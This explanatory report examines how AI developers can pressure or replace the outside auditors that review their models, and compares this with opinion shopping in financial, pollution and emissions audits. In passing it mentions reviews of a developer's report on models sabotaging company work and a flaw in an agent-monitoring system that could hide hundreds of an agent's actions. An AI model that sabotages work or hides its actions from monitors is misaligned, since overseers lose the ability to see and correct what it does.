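# Independence of Third-Party AI Auditors and Limits on Replacing Them After Unwelcome Findings

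## What is an independent AI auditor, and what counts as replacing one?

An independent AI auditor is an outside organisation that examines an AI company's models or safety practices and reports on them. The company being audited is called the developer. Many of the best-known auditors are nonprofits. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The developer usually chooses its auditor, negotiates the terms and decides whether to hire the same auditor again, so it can respond to an unwelcome finding by looking for another auditor. A finding is unwelcome if the developer would rather not receive it or see it in public, whether or not it is correct. Whether contracts, standards or laws should remove the option of switching depends partly on what an auditor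 does and what counts as replacing one.

### Kinds of audit

One common way to sort audits is by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) calls an audit first-party if the company's own staff do it, second-party if a contractor does it, and third-party if the auditor has no contract with the company. Its example of a third-party audit is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which showed that a commercial score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The paper reports the first broad survey of people who audit algorithms, based on a list of 438 individuals at 189 organisations, 152 survey responses and interviews with ten leaders in the field.

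On these definitions, nearly every organisation that AI developers now call a third-party auditor is a second-party auditor, because it works under a contract. The hiring-software company pymetrics funded a study of its product, and several of its employees were co-authors. When pymetrics promoted the study as a third-party audit, academics objected in an open letter. Even so, most of the recent writing on AI uses "third party" for any outside organisation, contracted or not.

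The stricter definition matters for replacement because a developer cannot dismiss ProPublica, but ProPublica also cannot see inside the company. According to *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), companies that assess themselves have better access to the relevant material but may also be more forgiving. A contracted outside auditor is a compromise between the two, because it gets some of that access but depends on the company that grants it.

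Audits also differ in what they examine. In a model evaluation, the auditor tests an AI model, for instance to see if it will help a user make a biological weapon. In a review of a developer's risk report, the auditor mostly reads the developer's reasons for considering a risk low and judges whether the evidence supports them. The nonprofit METR did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck calls the first fact generation and the second evidence analysis, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both, since the skills seem so different.

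An audit of the whole organisation is broader than either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, including governance records, staff interviews and models used only inside the company. They wrote in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They loosely estimate that an audit at that level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes a few weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more. Replacing an auditor probably costs more as audits get deeper, because the successor must learn about the company from scratch before reaching the point where its predecessor began to have doubts.

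### One engagement from selection to renewal

The developer selects the auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says its members engage outside assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. The developer's choice can extend to individual members of the audit team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with auditors who work inside the company, OpenAI often approves each team member.

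Both sides then agree on a contract, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators generally negotiate these contracts one by one and keep the terms confidential.

The developer also controls which model versions, documents and staff the auditor can access, and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. For example, NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, examine its Astra model for five business days before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that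 evaluators themselves wrote, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

The auditor controls the testing, at least when it insists on doing so. Under its published principles, SecureBio alone chooses the methods, does the analysis and writes its public reports.

The auditor then writes a draft, and the developer comments on it. Brundage and colleagues favour this step because the developer may spot factual errors or supply evidence that the auditor missed. They want the auditor to document the developer's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. This is the critical moment for replacement because the developer learns the finding before the public does.

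Control over the report is most open to dispute when it involves redaction, the removal of material before publication. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explained that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the contract excerpts it released require its written approval before assessors publish anything. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but does not let them redact results to hide poor performance. Deciding whether a detail is a trade secret or just embarrassing takes judgement, so it matters a lot who has the final say under the contract.

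The auditor may publish its own report, and the developer may summarise the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A developer's summary may be misleading. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that HireVue, another hiring-software company, was criticised for misrepresenting the results of an audit it had commissioned and for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

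When an auditor's contract comes up for renewal, the developer again decides whether to keep the auditor, and normally need not give a reason. Brundage and colleagues see a problem with this, because even when the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may believe that future work or continued access does.

### What independence consists of

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence shapes its conclusions, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no good reason to doubt that. An auditor can have one without the other. If its staff have friends at the developer, it may still judge fairly, but readers would be right to question its independence. Another auditor may disclose no conflicts of interest yet soften its wording because it wants next year's contract. Outsiders cannot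 observe an auditor's state of mind, so most rules regulate its circumstances.

Those circumstances fall into several parts, and an auditor can be strong on one and weak on another.

| Part | What it requires | Where it comes under strain in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The auditor and its staff hold no stake in the developer. | Many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors, but not every specialist, from direct holdings in the company under audit. |
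| Money | Pay does not depend on the result, and no single client supplies too much of the auditor's income. | Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. With so few leading developers, AI auditors may struggle to stay below it. |
| Staff ties | The people doing the audit have no close personal or career links to the developer. | METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff (NPR). |
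| Control of method | The auditor picks the tests and decides what counts as failure. | The developer controls time and access. SecureBio narrowed its assessment of Astra. |
| Control of publication | The auditor decides what its report concludes and when the public can read it. | OpenAI's contract excerpts require its approval first. |
| Security of tenure | The developer cannot end or withhold work because of a finding. | The developer normally decides on renewal alone. |

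Even an auditor that takes no money from AI companies can lose its position, because they can withdraw the access it needs to do its work. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledged, in a disclosure that NPR quoted, that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them.

Disclosure rules can leave out the terms on which a developer may dismiss its auditor. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for reporting on AI audits, has entries for how the developer selected the auditor, for conflicts of interest and for pay, but no separate entry for these terms. Protection from dismissal is not enough by itself to make an auditor independent, because a developer that owned its auditor could control it without dismissing it.

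### Forms of replacement

An invented case makes the forms of replacement easier to compare. A developer called Larkfield plans to release a new model on 1 June. An auditor called Tern has a contract until 31 July to test whether Larkfield's safeguards stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. On 1 May, Tern tells Larkfield in a draft report that the safeguards are inadequate. Larkfield's engineers think, perhaps correctly, that Tern's tests were unrealistic.

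Replacement is any change that stops Tern's work or passes it to someone else. The most direct form is dismissal, where Larkfield ends the contract before 31 July, perhaps before Tern has finished the report. If the contract is confidential, the public may not know what happened.

Larkfield could also let Tern finish, release the model, and choose not to renew the contract when it ends on 31 July (non-renewal). Because the contract has ended, Larkfield has broken no promise and owes nobody an explanation. Non-renewal doesn't change the finding about the current model, but a different auditor will examine the next one, and Tern and its competitors may conclude that unwelcome findings can lose them work.

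A less visible option is to keep Tern but change who works on the audit. Larkfield can ask Tern to take its lead tester off the project, or withdraw that person's permission to enter the building. Tern's name stays on the report, so readers see no change, even though the person who understood the problem no longer works on the audit.

Finally, Larkfield could hire a second auditor, Plover, to answer the same question in the remaining month. Hiring Plover does not in itself replace Tern, and readers benefit if Larkfield publishes both reports. Larkfield replaces Tern when it relies on Plover's milder conclusion and shelves Tern's. If Larkfield picked Plover because it expected a milder conclusion, it was opinion shopping, which means choosing or changing auditors to get a more favourable answer.

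Each of these acts could also have an innocent reason. Tern might have leaked confidential code, its lead tester might have accepted a job with a competitor of Larkfield, or Plover might know far more about cyberattacks. Outsiders would still see a bad finding followed by a change of auditor. If Larkfield instead shortened Tern's access or narrowed its task, Tern would still have the job. That would be pressure rather than replacement, though Larkfield might get much the same result.

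### Known cases

As of early December 2026, a web search and a news search found no public case of an AI developer dropping a contracted auditor because of its findings, though they may have missed one. In at least two cases, OpenAI kept working with an auditor that had reported problems. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a summary of their review of OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A month later, OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors for its next round of reviews, although with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* recorded that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with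 more than 90% for the best models, and OpenAI still engaged SecureBio to test Astra.

These examples are only partly reassuring, because both concern the same developer and involve findings that reached the public. A developer that meant to hide a finding and drop the auditor would leave no such public record. Redwood is not among the four assessors that OpenAI named in November, and an absence like this is usually what outsiders see when a developer does not renew an auditor's contract. Mother Jones gives no reason for the absence, and Redwood may never have wanted the work.

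Secrecy also weakens any conclusion drawn from the lack of cases. Under OpenAI's contract excerpts, the terms of the agreement and the auditor's own work product are confidential. An auditor under such terms could not freely publish its findings or explain how the engagement ended. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes do not name their evaluators, in which case outsiders would not notice a change.

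The nearest thing to a documented pattern of replacing auditors after unwelcome findings involves researchers without audit contracts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. These suspensions show that some developers have cut off access after criticism, though suspending a researcher's account is not the same as dismissing an auditor.

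Developers may also have had little need to replace auditors so far. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, not all of them written under contract. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, though some companies may have fixed problems quietly. A developer that can ignore a finding with few consequences has less reason to replace the auditor who made it. That could change if regulators or customers begin to act on auditors' conclusions.

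## How does the power to replace an auditor affect what the public learns?

A developer that can replace its auditor can distort what the public learns through pressure or selection. An auditor under pressure softens a finding to keep the work. With selection, every auditor reports honestly, but the developer publishes only the most favourable report or keeps only the most favourable auditor. A rule that works well against pressure may do nothing about selection.

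*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of a financial audit as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor will both discover a problem in the client's accounting system and report it. An auditor that discovers 80% of serious problems and reports 90% of those has a 72% chance of telling the public about any given problem. If fear of losing the client leads it to report only half of what it discovers, the chance falls to 40%. Under selection, neither rate changes, because the auditor still finds the problem and writes it down, but readers see a different auditor's report.

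### Pressure

*Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the standard economic account of the pressure on auditors. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the steps of this account before criticising them. An auditor's first year with a client costs the most, because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Auditors competing for a new client therefore offer a first-year fee below their costs, which accountants call low-balling. The winner expects to recover the loss by charging more than the work costs in later years, a surplus that economists call a quasi-rent. The auditor loses this surplus if the client leaves unexpectedly, so the client gains bargaining power over the auditor after the first year.

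Tern, the invented auditor of Larkfield's cyberattack safeguards, can show how much money might be involved. Suppose Tern expects Larkfield's fees to exceed its costs by $1 million a year for the next five years. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 next year counts for as much as $1.00 today, and the five payments together are worth about $3.8 million now:

1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵ ≈ 3.79

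Suppose also that Larkfield makes one decision about whether Tern keeps all of this work. The chance of renewal is 90% after a favourable report and 50% after an unwelcome one. An unwelcome finding therefore lowers the client's expected value to Tern from $3.4 million to $1.9 million, a loss of about $1.5 million. This can matter even if Larkfield never threatens anyone, as long as Tern guesses how Larkfield will react.

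A surplus of $1 million a year is high for AI auditing at present, because it exceeds Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the full price of a basic audit. With a surplus of $100,000 a year, the same finding would cost Tern about $150,000. The loss also depends on how much the finding changes the chance of renewal. If Larkfield had a 90% chance of renewing whatever Tern concluded, the finding would cost Tern nothing, however profitable the client was. Limits on replacement can reduce a finding's effect on the chance of renewal without reducing the auditor's income.

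A developer also loses something when it replaces its auditor. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, describe the relationship in DeAngelo's theory as a bilateral monopoly, in which each side would lose by parting. Larkfield would have to explain its systems to a successor and might have to delay a release, so it has a reason to replace Tern only if a milder report is worth more to it than avoiding that work and possible delay. These drawbacks are less of an obstacle when a lot of revenue depends on the release.

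Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. The objection weakens the explanation of where the surplus comes from, but the calculation for Tern requires only that a surplus exists, whatever its source. *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* derives both low-balling and impaired independence without assuming outside costs of switching auditors. In its model, the current auditor and its client know more than rival bidders do about how the cost and quality of future audits will vary.

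The auditor may not notice that it is giving in. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, honest professionals can still be unable to judge impartially, and auditors are at particular risk because the organisations they audit hire, pay and sometimes fire them. Tern's staff might sincerely come to think that "inadequate" was too strong and that "leaves room for improvement" was fairer. Threatening to punish dishonesty would do little, since nobody at Tern would believe they were being dishonest.

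### Selection

Now suppose that all auditors are immune to pressure. Larkfield's safeguards are inadequate, but testing is imperfect, and any competent auditor has a 20% chance of passing them by mistake. If Larkfield commissions three audits whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one auditor passes the safeguards is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. By publishing only a passing result, Larkfield raises the chance of misleading the public from 20% to 49%, even though every auditor works as carefully as before.

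With five auditors the figure is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. A larger market of auditors can carry out more audits, but it also gives a developer more chances to find a favourable answer. According to the American Accounting Association, Wilkins, Newton and colleagues found that competition among financial auditors makes opinion shopping more common.

Auditors' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because they may use the same public tests, hire people with the same training and depend on the same documents from the developer. This correlation reduces the benefit of shopping for an auditor. Suppose that half the time a shared influence leads all three auditors to the same verdict, and the other half of the time they judge independently. The chance of at least one pass is then half of 20% plus half of 49%, or about 34%. If they always agreed, it would be 20%, and neither Larkfield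 nor readers would gain anything from the extra audits. Auditors who approach a problem differently are more likely to catch one another's mistakes but also give a developer more verdicts to choose from, so the value of that variety depends on whether readers see all the reports.

Economists have studied the same problem in credit ratings, where a company that issues a bond or a similar asset pays an agency to rate it. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable before auctioning the asset. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but inflated ratings appeared much later. In a shorter account of the work, Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that complexity was the trigger. They assume that each agency's forecast is unbiased. For simple assets, the forecasts are similar and issuers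 gain little by shopping around, but when assets are complex enough, the forecasts differ and the highest may be far above the truth.

Suppose a model's safeguards deserve 60 points out of 100, and three auditors score them with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the three scores averages about 62. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the highest score averages about 73. AI audits seem much closer to the second case, since auditors can reasonably disagree about which tests are realistic and what counts as a failure. If so, selecting the most favorable auditor could seriously distort results even if every auditor resists pressure.

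Even when every report is published, a developer can also raise its share of passes through its choice of which auditors to renew. Suppose half of the available auditors are lenient and would pass an inadequate system 50% of the time, while the other half are strict and would pass it 10% of the time. All are honest but disagree about how much evidence to demand. A developer whose systems remain inadequate keeps its auditor after each pass and picks a new one at random after each fail. In the long run, lenient auditors do about 64% of its audits, and about 36% of the audits are passes, compared with 30% if it picked an auditor at random every time. The increase is modest, but it would be larger if the developer could tell in advance which auditors were lenient, as it might from their published reports.

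### What each remedy reaches

A for-cause clause is a contract term that lets the developer dismiss an auditor only for listed reasons, such as a leak of confidential code. It counters pressure on the auditor by protecting part of the auditor's surplus from retaliation. How much it protects depends on the length of the contract. The table shows what a finding at the start of the five years would cost Tern if a for-cause clause protected the first part of that period. As before, the finding lowers the chance of keeping any unprotected work from 90% to 50%.

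| Length of protected contract | Surplus still at risk | Cost of the unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8 million | $1.5 million |
| One year | $2.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Three years | $1.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Five years | None | None |

A strong for-cause clause in a one-year contract removes only about a quarter of the pressure, because most of what Tern hopes to earn comes after the contract ends. In a three-year contract, the same clause removes about two thirds. With either contract, the clause does little to protect an auditor that reports near the end of the term, because it will soon need the contract renewed.

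The clause does very little to stop Larkfield from choosing which audit report to publish. Larkfield can keep Tern until its contract ends and pay it in full, while also hiring Plover and publishing only Plover's milder report. This doesn't break the clause, because Larkfield hasn't dismissed anyone.

A rule that developers must disclose every audit they commission would address this problem much better. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and each auditor passes a safe system 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A reader who sees a single pass, and correctly believes it was the only audit, should put the chance that the system is safe at 82%. If the reader learns that two other auditors failed the same system, and the three auditors' errors are independent, the chance drops to about 7%, even though the favourable report is unchanged.

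Disclosure would not remove the pressure on Tern, however, and could increase it. If Larkfield knows that it cannot withhold Tern's report, it has more reason to press Tern to change it while it is still a draft. It might also dismiss Tern before the report is finished. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover unfinished audits. A for-cause clause would also help by keeping the auditor in place until it had written its conclusions.

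Disclosure is also less effective against selection through renewals. In the example of lenient and strict auditors, the developer published every report and still ended up with lenient auditors most of the time. Readers could notice that it changed auditors after each failing report, but they would have had no such sign if it had chosen a lenient auditor at the start and kept it. A for-cause clause would not help in that case either, and might stop a later manager from replacing the lenient auditor with a stricter one.

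### Reputation and other clients

The main objection to the theory of pressure, which DeAngelo also raised, is that an auditor that hides a problem to please one client may lose its other clients if they find out. In Simunic and Stein's summary, the surplus from those other clients serves as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Large audit firms should therefore be more independent than small ones.

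The bond changes Tern's calculation. Tern saves $1.5 million by softening its finding. Suppose it has ten other clients, each worth $3.8 million to it, and would lose them all if the softening were discovered. Softening then pays only if the chance of discovery is below about 4%. That threshold rises to about 20% with two other clients and 40% with one. The small number of leading AI developers is a problem because an auditor that specialises in their models can't have many comparable clients.

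Reynolds and Francis tested whether auditors are more lenient with important clients at the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales of all the companies the firm audited, so losing it would hardly matter to the firm as a whole. But local offices dealt with the clients and signed the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of the sales audited by its local office. Among 2,439 companies that had reported losses or negative cash flow in 1996, those that were important clients of the local office were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive the next year. Auditors also seemed to allow them less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis explain this by the greater damage that a bad audit of a large company would do to the auditor's reputation, and by the larger lawsuits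 that would follow.

The result counts against the simple prediction that auditors go easy on whoever pays them most. However, the researchers assumed that auditors treat small clients objectively and measured large ones against them, so they could not have detected leniency towards everyone. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as evidence against part of the reasoning behind a proposed independence rule. The accountants' professional body had argued in a 1997 white paper that existing incentives were enough to keep auditors independent, and Antle, Griffin and colleagues wrote *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (1997) for that body to accompany the white paper. These connections are an example of the problem under discussion, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

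The result probably doesn't carry over to AI. Reynolds and Francis note that the damages sought in a lawsuit over a 10% fall in General Motors' value would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. A mistaken conclusion about a model's safeguards causes investor losses less directly, so AI auditors probably have less to fear from lawsuits.

The reputation argument also assumes that other clients would leave an auditor they knew to be lenient. Simunic and Stein describe a theory by Dopuch and Simunic in which managers pay for a credible auditor because investors can't otherwise tell whether the managers are honest. Developers would have a similar reason to value credibility if customers, insurers or regulators acted on audit reports. If nobody acts on the reports, a developer may prefer a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency could attract clients. Reputation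 doesn't prevent selection in either case, because the auditor whose favourable report the developer published has done nothing wrong.

### Auditors that take no fee

A nonprofit that refuses payment from developers has no surplus to lose, so the calculation in dollars doesn't apply to it. But it still needs access, and METR's disclosure showed that access can matter to such an organisation as money does to Tern. There is no obvious way to put a dollar value on access, but for an organisation whose purpose is to study the most advanced models, losing it might well be worse than losing a paying client.

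Even if an auditor refuses payment, the developer can still decide which nonprofits to invite and which to invite back. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that some third-party audits may in practice be no different from a company's review of itself, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides what it can examine, and little happens afterwards. An auditor that works for free changes only the payment condition.

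### Readers who discount favourable reports

Readers who know how the system works can partly correct for it by trusting favourable reports less. In the example where half of all systems are safe, a reader who knows that the developer commissioned three audits and would publish only a pass should put the chance of safety at 67%, instead of the 82% that a single audit would justify. That reader isn't misled, but still knows less than someone who could see all three reports, and can't tell which developers are hiding two fails.

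Scepticism also hurts developers that don't shop around for auditors. Suppose half of developers commission one audit, the other half commission three and publish only a pass, and readers can't tell which is which. Readers should then give every published pass the same 73% credibility. A developer that accepted its first result loses 9 percentage points because of what the others did, and has less reason to behave well next time.

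Investors can respond to the change of auditor itself. *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches* analyses how share prices respond when a company announces a new auditor, and concludes that the response depends on the opinion the old auditor gave before the switch. A switch can be good for investors, but it can also lower the share price, even when switching costs nothing and the company and its auditor are not colluding. To interpret a switch this way, investors need to know that it happened and what the previous auditor thought. When an AI developer's contracts are confidential, the public may not know either of these things.

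A developer that does not shop for favorable auditors could try to avoid suspicion by naming its auditor and the question to be studied before the work begins, and promising to publish the result. It could then not replace that auditor quietly, but this would not prove that it had commissioned no other audits, because confidentiality agreements could prevent unnamed auditors from disclosing their work.

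## What happened in other industries where firms chose their own auditors?

A randomised trial of pollution audits in India provides the best evidence that auditors report differently when clients cannot choose or dismiss them. Researchers studied financial audits, car emissions tests and credit ratings in much larger samples, but without randomisation, so they had to infer leniency from patterns in the records.

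### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could already decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

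The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a new system that differed from the old one in four ways.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose. | The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price. | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees. |
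| Rechecks | Nobody routinely repeated the readings. | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings without warning. |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched the rechecks. |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without attracting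 attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. Among particle readings, 39% of the auditors' still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on more honest firms joining the scheme. The same firms reported differently depending on who hired them and whether anyone checked their work, which is strong evidence that an auditor's reports depend on its circumstances as well as its honesty.

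About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

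The trial didn't isolate the effect of random assignment, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can pay its assigned auditor on the side if the regulator never rechecks the auditor's readings. Even with rechecks, auditors with a reputation for leniency still win clients if plants choose their own auditors. And an assigned auditor may not do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

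There is some separate evidence on two parts of the Gujarat reform, the reward for accuracy and the rechecks by engineers. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the reward began, though other changes at that time could have contributed. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old system after engineers had rechecked another plant they audited. There is no such evidence on the assignment of auditors. The new system prevented plants from dismissing an auditor to get a better report, but it also took away their choice of auditor at the start and at renewal. A for-cause clause would leave them both choices, so the Gujarat results provide little evidence about how well one would work without the other reforms.

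### Financial audits

A financial auditor with a serious reservation about a company's accounts can issue a qualified opinion, and one that doubts the company will stay in business can give a going-concern warning. Chow and Rice (1982) found that, in a random sample of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. However, they did not systematically move to audit firms that had issued fewer qualified opinions, and limited data suggested that switching did not bring them clean opinions more often.

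If that is right, companies gained little from replacing their auditors, but the auditors could still be under pressure, because an auditor that loses a client after a qualified opinion loses the income whether or not the client gets a more favorable opinion elsewhere. Chow and Rice's results therefore fit the theory that auditors are under pressure reasonably well, even though they are evidence against successful opinion shopping.

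Later work challenged the conclusion that opinion shopping fails, because companies that change auditors may be in worse condition than those that don't. Suppose that after unfavourable opinions, 100 companies keep their auditors and 100 change them, and 70 in each group get another unfavourable opinion the next year. If the companies that changed were in worse condition, their old auditors might have given 85 of them an unfavourable opinion. Changing auditors would then have spared 15 companies, but comparing the two groups' actual opinions would show no difference.

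*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated what opinion British companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the same method to US companies, using 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals from 1996 to 1998. A statistical model estimates the probability of an unfavourable opinion from a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether it changed auditors. Each company therefore gets two probabilities, one for keeping its auditor and one for hiring a new one. In both countries, companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when their estimated chance of a clean opinion was better with a new one.

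In the US data, the model predicted that 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%) lowered the company's probability of an unfavourable opinion, by 18 percentage points on average. Lennox classed these as opinion shopping. For the other 686 companies, changing auditors raised the probability slightly. Across all the dismissals, the average benefit is less than 2 percentage points, which helps explain why earlier US studies found no effect.

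The 17% is an estimate of motive based on who stood to benefit. A company that switched auditors for a lower fee would count as an opinion shopper if its new auditor was also more likely to give a clean opinion. The model might also miss problems that the old auditor knew about but that didn't show up in the financial data. Still, the suspected shoppers dismissed their auditors later, an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. This would make sense if they waited until they had a good idea of what the auditor would conclude.

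Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit, also seem to have noticed opinion shopping. They approved 38% of the suspected shopping dismissals but 65% of the others. Independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved of opinion shopping, either because managers pushed them out or because they wanted no part in it. The data include only dismissals that went ahead, so they don't show how many the committees prevented. US companies also had to disclose auditor changes and recent disagreements promptly, which may have deterred some shopping but evidently did not stop all of it.

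Later studies mostly support these results, although many use the same method and so share its weaknesses. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes a study of more than 11,000 distressed US companies from 2004 to 2012, after the US had tightened its rules on auditor independence. The study suggests that troubled companies could still find auditors who were less likely to raise concerns. The American Accounting Association reports, apparently from the same study, that an estimated 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. Of these, 16% received a going-concern warning, compared with 28% of the others. The 57% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, which was a share of dismissals at both healthy and distressed companies.

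A company may be able to get a more favorable audit opinion without changing audit firms. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) found that US companies avoided going-concern warnings by moving to another office of the same firm. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) found that companies in China succeeded by getting their audit firm to change the partner in charge. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of this in Spain, where companies did shop successfully by changing firms. A limit that covers only the firm named in the contract could therefore miss some replacements, though how many probably varies between countries.

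A new auditor's more favourable opinion can be correct, since the previous auditor may have been wrong. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* summarises research on companies that changed audit offices and reports that they more often wanted better information than a way to hide bad news. They tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise. But companies also have some freedom in how they estimate figures such as future losses, and *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that discretionary changes that raised reported income were larger and more frequent after a company changed auditors. Companies that raised their reported income this way were also more likely to correct their accounts later, which suggests that some new auditors had been too permissive.

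New auditors can also be less accurate because they know less about the company. Lennox (1998), in *Bankrupcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found this in British data and warned that forcing companies to change auditors periodically could make audit reports less accurate. The finding supports limits on dismissing auditors, which avoid this loss of knowledge, and is an argument against compulsory rotation.

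Compulsory retention and compulsory rotation also affect pressure on auditors differently. Retention makes a client keep its auditor for a set term and, like a for-cause clause, protects the auditor only until that term ends. Rotation makes the auditor leave when its term ends, so a favourable report can't win it a renewal, but a client that is free to dismiss the auditor earlier can still threaten to do so. *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) used a laboratory experiment to test whether either rule, or both together, would make auditors less willing to issue biased reports. Gujarat's old three-year limit, a form of rotation, failed to make audits reliable when plants could choose every successor.

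### Emissions tests and credit ratings

Car owners in New York State choose where to have their emissions tested. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 private facilities from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. A loyal customer may bring in thousands of dollars a year in servicing and repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

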